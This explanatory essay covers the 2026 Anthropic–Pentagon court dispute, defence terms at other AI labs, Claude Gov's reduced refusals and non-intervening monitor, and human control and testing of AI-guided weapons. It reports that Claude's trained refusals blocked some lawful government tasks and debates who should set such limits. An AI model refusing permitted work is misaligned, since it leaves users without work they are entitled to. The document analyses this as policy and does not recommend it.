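In its final decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic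 refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

The judges in San Francisco and Washington interpreted some of the same events differently. One of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The disagreement over the operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor a question, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company had no objection. These details weaken the evidence that Claude would fail in combat, but a customer still cannot fully predict what a model will refuse.

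The legal disagreement is mostly about motive. The D.C. Circuit majority read "manipulate" to include skilful control without bad intent, so on its reading the law covers "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now count as a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson raised the same problem in dissent and argued that Congress meant the law for "nefarious actors" who work by deception. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

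After September, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own contracts and the work others do under them. The ruling did not restore Hegseth's much wider ban, so a company that makes fighter jet parts could still use Claude in its accounts department.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to base a forecast on.

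### The terms other laboratories accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees. His remark suggests that OpenAI's model came with some safeguards, but it is poor evidence of what they do because he was an angry competitor.

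Google and xAI were among the first companies to supply models for GenAI.mil, which staff can use for sensitive but unclassified work, according to Defense Mirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy*. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of joining the platform, so Google and xAI probably faced the same demand. Their contracts could still differ on details such as who maintains the model or what the company may monitor.

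| Laboratory | Role at the Pentagon | Position on uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On classified networks through partners until the dispute | Dropped most restrictions, kept two |
| OpenAI | Announced an agreement on 27 February 2026 | Reported "safety layer" |
| Google | Supplies GenAI.mil | Probably accepted all lawful uses |
| xAI | Supplies GenAI.mil | Probably accepted all lawful uses |

The Pentagon's standard any-lawful-use clause should reduce such differences over time. It applies to any contract for AI services, so a laboratory that wants military work will find it hard to keep its own usage policy. Laboratories can still differ in how they train their models, because the clause cancels the customer's promise to follow a usage policy but does not remove refusals trained into the model.

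The Washington court's reasoning could affect other companies, because it relied on restrictions inside Claude as well as on Anthropic's contract. OpenAI or Google could agree by contract to every lawful use and still supply a model that declines some lawful requests. The Pentagon would then have a similar complaint, although it would probably ask a cooperative supplier for a fix instead of banning it.

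### Have laboratories changed their models?

Anthropic has supplied Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. When it announced the models publicly that June, it said they refused less often when working with classified material and were better at languages and dialects important to national security. Automatic safeguards in the commercial version can detect a harmful request and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov instead has a limited monitor that scores the risk of each request but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

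Some of this meets a fairly strict test of steering. Anthropic made a model that works readily with classified documents because government customers wanted one, and few civilian customers need it. Better language skills are closer to a new capability, though civilian users would benefit from them too. But these are adjustments to a model Anthropic had developed for the general market. If the military had bought nothing, Anthropic would presumably still have built an almost equally capable Claude, but not the government version.

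The evidence is thin because it concerns only one laboratory and comes mostly from that laboratory's own statements. Laboratories could have done more extensive work under classified contracts. An army with unusual needs can also train a model itself, as Israel's Unit 8200 did for spoken Arabic.

More usually, a laboratory builds a capability before the government seeks it, as happened with Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos and announced in April 2026 that it would make the model available for defensive cybersecurity. The press soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, while the government was defending its sanctions against Anthropic in court. Amodei and White House officials also discussed working together on the model. The government wanted the capability enough to deal with a company it had labelled a security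 risk.

If military and civilian requirements move further apart, laboratories may have to sell separate versions, an option Holland & Knight advises contractors to consider. A laboratory that earns less than 1% of its revenue from the military has little reason to change the product that everyone else buys. Separate versions would limit how far the Pentagon's preferences spread. But if a requirement is very easy to meet, such as a small change in how a model answers political questions, a company might find it easier to make that change in every version.

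### Who should set the limits?

One argument for leaving the decision to governments is that they are accountable to the public. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace a laboratory's chief executive. An appeals court majority in Washington wrote that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

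Another argument is practical, that commanders need to know in advance what their equipment will do. The court's majority worried that operations could fail because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A force using five suppliers with five policies could struggle to track what each allowed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, who also filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of something the military depends on.

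Suppliers can answer that they know their models' weaknesses best. A helicopter maker can state a maximum load without being accused of taking over military command. Anthropic similarly objected to autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough. Tests could confirm or refute that claim about the product, and the objection should weaken as models improve.

The objection to mass surveillance is different because better models would strengthen it. Agencies may already be allowed to collect many separate pieces of information about a person. If AI can easily combine them for everyone in the country, "any lawful use" permits something that legislators may never have considered. The government's best reply is that Congress should then address this by law, rather than a company by contract. But Congress may take years to act, while a contract takes effect at once.

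The power a supplier gains by setting limits depends on how many competitors it has. If several laboratories offer similar models, the Pentagon can buy from another one, so a refusal is closer to an ordinary business decision than a veto. Hegseth said there were many other suppliers. If only one laboratory had a capability the military badly needed, or if all of them adopted the same restriction, private companies would in effect be making military policy.

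It also depends on whether the supplier keeps any control after delivery. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called during an emergency. Even if Anthropic meant this as a concession, a commander could reasonably object to needing a company's permission in the middle of an attack. There is much less uncertainty when both sides know a fixed rule beforehand and the supplier cannot access the model.

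Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Whether the government may also punish a company for its terms is a harder question. If it may, other laboratories will weigh the risk of punishment before they propose any limits, including ones that officials might have found useful.

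## What happens to testing and human control, and do those practices spread?

Amodei refused to allow Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare partly because he thought the model was not yet reliable enough. Ukraine, NATO and the Pentagon all want people to stay responsible for the use of force, but they mean different things by human control. They also want different amounts of proof that a weapon works before soldiers use it.

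### Four kinds of control

A person can control an AI weapon in at least four ways, and losing the radio link affects each of them differently.

| Form of control | What the person decides | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Which vehicle or soldier to attack | The choice stands, but the person can't change it |
| Approving the strike | Whether to attack something the software has found | An approved attack continues, and without approval the weapon should hold fire |
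| Supervising | Whether to stop an attack under way | The person loses control |
| Setting limits beforehand | Where, when and against what kinds of target the weapon may act | The limits still apply if the software follows them |

Officials often call a person who makes the final decision "in the loop" and one who only oversees the process "on the loop". Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), Scharre said the directive set out a review process but did not settle which role people should have.

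The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input, even if an operator can override it. It is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives munitions that lock on after launch as an example of semi-autonomous weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly excludes from autonomous weapons drones that wait for the right moment to hit a target someone has designated. By these definitions, a Ukrainian pilot who marks a truck and lets software fly the last 500 metres is using a semi-autonomous weapon.

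Official standards of control are vaguer. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian army website. An "appropriate" standard lets commanders vary the amount of control with the situation, while "meaningful" suggests a minimum that states have not agreed on. British doctrine uses both words, so the wording is a poor guide to what a soldier does.

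### When the link fails

When Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced the results of its September 2026 guidance test, it said that a human still decides on each strike and that the drones had to hit their targets in "fully autonomous mode". Both can be true, because the pilot chooses the target vehicle and the software completes the attack.

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. While the video link works, the pilot can watch and, if the software allows it, call off the attack. Once jamming cuts the link, the pilot can't stop it, even if the target truck pulls up beside a bus or a soldier tries to surrender. Gunners already accept that they can't recall a shell, but a shell lands roughly where they aimed it, whereas a drone follows its target, possibly into a village.

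The pilot's decision also covers only the object the pilot chose. Early guidance modules sometimes lost a vehicle behind an obstacle, and a module that then locks onto a nearby car will attack something nobody selected. To use invented numbers, if pilots choose a legitimate target 98% of the time and the software stays on it 95% of the time, about 7% of attacks will go wrong, mostly because of the software. A rule requiring human approval therefore can't replace testing.

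Longer flights further weaken human control over a strike. If an officer picks a particular fuel depot before launch, the drone attacks a target that a person chose, even if it flies for an hour without a communications link. If the officer instead specifies a stretch of road and a type of vehicle, the software selects the target within those limits. The officer could describe either case as a human decision to strike.

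Ukraine's rules are unclear. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that the ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. But the article also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. The ministry may have a working rule without having published the definitions and procedures outsiders would need to check it.

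At least one unit may already have gone beyond that rule. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist that roughly two years earlier, ten AI-controlled quadcopters with no link to an operator flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut, under instructions to attack whatever they detected. Crews then sent other drones to inspect the result and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. His account is the only public evidence of such killings, and the attack may predate the current rule. If the account is accurate, removing the pilot was already technically easy in 2024, at least for a unit that did not need to distinguish between targets.

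Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". He says operators are under pressure to defer to the software, and that nothing changes when an operator disagrees with it and turns out to be right. This objection is strongest where software proposes the target, as it did for the Israeli officers who spent about 20 seconds on each name. It is weaker for drones with terminal guidance, because the pilot finds the target first and has no machine recommendation to defer to. As developers add automatic detection to these drones, pilots will more often be judging targets proposed by software, as the Israeli officers were.

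### Do AI gun turrets fit the rule?

An AI gun turret can find and follow a target by itself, so the important question is who decides to fire. If an operator approves each target, the turret fits Ukraine's stated rule. If the operator only switches it on and watches, it is an autonomous weapon by the American definition and seems to break Ukraine's rule. Shuster reported that some Ukrainian units have experimented with systems that decide when to fire.

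Speed is a better reason than jamming to leave the operator out. A turret in a fixed position can avoid jamming by using a cable to its operator, but a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour crosses a kilometre in 20 seconds. An operator could approve one target in that time, but probably not ten arriving together. Limits set beforehand may be enough for a turret that fires only at drones, in airspace that the army has closed to its own aircraft. A turret covering a road would need more than that, because it would have to recognise civilians, wounded soldiers and people trying to surrender.

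The same turret could work with or without human approval, depending on a software setting. A buyer who wants to keep a person in the decision therefore has to put the approval step in the requirement and check that a unit cannot simply turn it off.

### Testing in a hurry

Ukraine runs short trials, buys what passes and relies on combat to find the remaining faults. The Pentagon has started to copy this urgency. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's own account, that Hegseth said in a speech on 12 January 2026 that barriers in areas such as contracting and "test and evaluation" were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The United States did not go to war with Iran until almost seven weeks later, so this "wartime approach" began as a policy for preparing to fight.

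Hegseth's AI strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless it is set by statute, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Many of the Pentagon's safeguards, including Directive 3000.09, are its own policies rather than laws. The board could therefore perhaps waive parts of the directive, although there is no public record of it doing so.

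Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy leaves out the ethical use of AI. However, the strategy does not cancel the existing preference for human control, so commanders could read the two policies differently. In the speech, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" as AI that is truthful, secure and lawful. This definition does not replace a performance test, because an AI weapon could meet all three conditions in the laboratory and still fail in fog.

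Some testing rules do come from statute. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, lists several in the defence act signed in December 2025. One required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write standards for the performance, testing, security and ethical use of AI models. The board cannot waive that duty, but the act lets the team decide how demanding the standards are.

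Courtney's account also suggests that careful testing is only part of the delay. The armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software on their networks, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days. The services have no common standard for how much evidence is enough, so the Navy would have to retest a model for ship turbines even if the Air Force had already certified it for monitoring aircraft engines. The services could save months by accepting each other's results, without making any test easier. Waiving tests would also save months, but everyone would know less about the product.

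The Pentagon's testing manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, a rule that is particularly valuable for AI. Ukraine's Avengers team keeps the same separation.

### The American rules in late 2026

Directive 3000.09 only determines which weapons need extra review, Lawfare explains, though it is often mistaken for a ban on autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reports, and in 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The directive may have discouraged companies from proposing weapons that would need the review, or the Pentagon may have had none that met the criteria. In either case, the Pentagon had little practice with the review before the present rush.

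President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and requires annual reviews after that. No update seems to have been made public by early December, so the January 2023 version is apparently still in force.

The memorandum is less hostile to testing than Hegseth's speech. It requires AI for national security to be reliable and controllable, and orders officials to write standard testing methods. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". On a strict reading, a drone that has lost the link to its operator does not meet this definition, but armies want terminal guidance so that drones can keep going without a link. The new directive could resolve the conflict by accepting limits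 built into the software, such as a rule that the drone must abandon the attack if it loses sight of its target.

People disagree about how much the definitions need to change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for an update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole sequence from finding a target to hitting it as a weapon system. That would make a big difference for software like Maven. Under the present definition, a missile is not autonomous if a person approved its target, even if that person had only seconds to check each target on a list of 1,000.

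Congress may write some of this into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence act on 10 June that would codify the directive's review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the draft:

- operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end its operation
- the weapon must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
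- the Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- AI may not take the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The draft also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it evidently treats the safeguards as a condition for buying autonomous weapons, not a reason to avoid them.

None of this seems to have become law by December. POGO (2026), a Washington watchdog group, reports that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but an attempt to bring the Senate draft to the floor failed by 50 votes to 46. In September the two chambers still had to agree on a text, and in November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by its Senate bill number.

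The Pentagon's budget request, meanwhile, would cut funding for its independent testing office by two thirds. The draft act would add to the office's duties by having it check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

### Is combat a good enough test?

The best argument for short trials is that soldiers die while they wait for equipment. More testing is worth the delay if

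p × H > d × B

where p is the chance that the extra testing finds a serious fault that developers can fix, H is the number of lives the fault would otherwise cost, d is the delay in days and B is the number of lives the product would save each day. Suppose a guidance system would save one life a day and a fuller test takes 60 days. With a 10% chance of finding a serious fault, the test is worth it only if the fault would kill more than 600 people. In peacetime B is close to zero, so the same test is easy to justify. These figures are made up, but they explain how a careful official could reasonably demand a long test in one country and skip it in another.

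Combat also creates conditions that a test range cannot easily reproduce. Some combat reports from Ukraine describe the Altius and HX-2 drones performing much worse than they did in official tests. The US Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields". Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued guidance in November to shorten the approval process for weapons that bring down drones.

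Critics can reply that missed targets are much easier to notice in combat than wrongful deaths. A crew that sees its drone miss a tank complains to the manufacturer. But if the software mistakes a civilian van for a military truck and the drone hits it, the video shows a burning vehicle, and the strike may count as a success.

Suppose software makes 1,000 attacks, missing 200 times and hitting civilian vehicles 10 times. If reviewers recognise only two of those 10 mistakes, the recorded rate of wrongful attacks is 0.2% instead of 1%. Engineers then see 100 misses for every recorded wrongful attack, when the true ratio is 20 to one. They will probably spend their time on the misses, even if they care about civilians. More combat doesn't correct this, because reviewers keep overlooking the same kinds of mistakes.

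Someone has to investigate, which is difficult near a front line that nobody can safely visit. Almost nine months after the Minab school strike, the Pentagon had published no findings. The Senate draft's targeting records and incident reports would help if units report their own mistakes.

The critics are more persuasive about wrongful attacks and the defenders about jamming and reliability, but armies can act on both arguments. Tests for misidentification need not take long, since developers can run a model on thousands of labelled images of vans, ambulances and wrecks in an afternoon. An army can also give a new weapon to a few units first, or restrict it to areas without civilians, while testing continues. The formula overstates what soldiers lose to testing if it is based on the assumption that they get nothing until the last test is finished.

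The case for speed also depends on the product. It is strong for a drone module that soldiers need this month and weak for the office software on GenAI.mil, where a delay of a few weeks is unlikely to kill anyone. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models applies regardless of how urgently they are needed.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts specific types of arms. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, a group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it is binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

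*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the draft's wording became weaker overnight. At about two in the morning, it still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block an agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

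*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts 98 states in favour of binding rules. JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a looser standard. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", given that consensus ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules.

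The experts will at least have to produce a text, but it will come too late to affect the weapons that armies are now buying. Ukraine's technical requirements for drones change every one to three months, so they could change 8 to 24 times before the experts finish. There is little evidence that the war caused the deadlock. Russia had already argued in a 2024 paper that the talks must respect states' defence interests, and it can make the same legal argument whether or not it is using such weapons in Ukraine.

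The United States and China have both endorsed human control in general terms. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account that AI should be "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement. "Involved" could also cover all four kinds of control, including a pilot marking one truck and an officer drawing a zone on a map and letting the software choose.

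### Do these practices reach civilian AI?

As with products, wartime practice counts as an influence on the rules for civilian AI only if someone can trace a changed rule to military work, for example through a contract term or a document that cites it. If laboratories and armies both shorten their tests because their competitors are moving fast, that is a parallel change and doesn't count. There seems to be no documented case of a civilian regulator loosening or tightening its AI rules because of testing practice in Ukraine, Gaza or Iran.

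The clearest documented influence is that of civilian practice on the military. NSPM-11 directs officials to make the rules for AI in national security systems as consistent as they can with those for the government's civilian systems, where appropriate, and names the civilian guidance to follow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, also said the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry". Companies were already releasing models quickly before the Pentagon adopted its 30-day rule, so the rule cannot explain their pace.

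The dispute with Anthropic probably influenced military rules too. In March, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Three months later, NSPM-11 required contracts or other measures to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The memorandum does not mention Anthropic, but its timing and wording make a connection likely. The rule covers who controls a model and has little to do with whether anyone has tested the model properly.

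Claude Gov, which has fewer refusals and weaker monitoring, comes closest to a documented case of military customers changing a laboratory's safety practice. It shows that national security customers can obtain different safeguards. But Anthropic was already supplying it almost a year before the war with Iran, and it is a separate product, so it is not evidence that wartime urgency produced those safeguards or that civilian users received them.

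Similar rules for human approval in civilian and military AI are easy to mistake for evidence that one influenced the other. A company might require a person's permission before an AI agent deletes files or spends money, much as a military might require a pilot to confirm a drone's target. Both rules limit the damage from a mistake, and engineers could easily have arrived at them separately. Showing influence would require finding a laboratory that took its approval rules from a military project, or an army that took its rules from a laboratory.

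NSPM-11 could bring military practices to AI laboratories. It calls for partnerships with willing companies that may include joint red-team exercises, in which people attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. It also orders research on making AI reliable and steerable, and includes plans to publish some of the testing methods. If a laboratory adopted one of these methods for its civilian models, military work would have made civilian AI safer. There is no public evidence yet that this has happened.

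A proper study of how military contracts influence AI laboratories would compare laboratories that took them with similar ones that did not, and check whether their testing or safety policies diverged afterwards. This would be difficult in the United States because the Pentagon has agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, leaving few comparable laboratories without a military contract.
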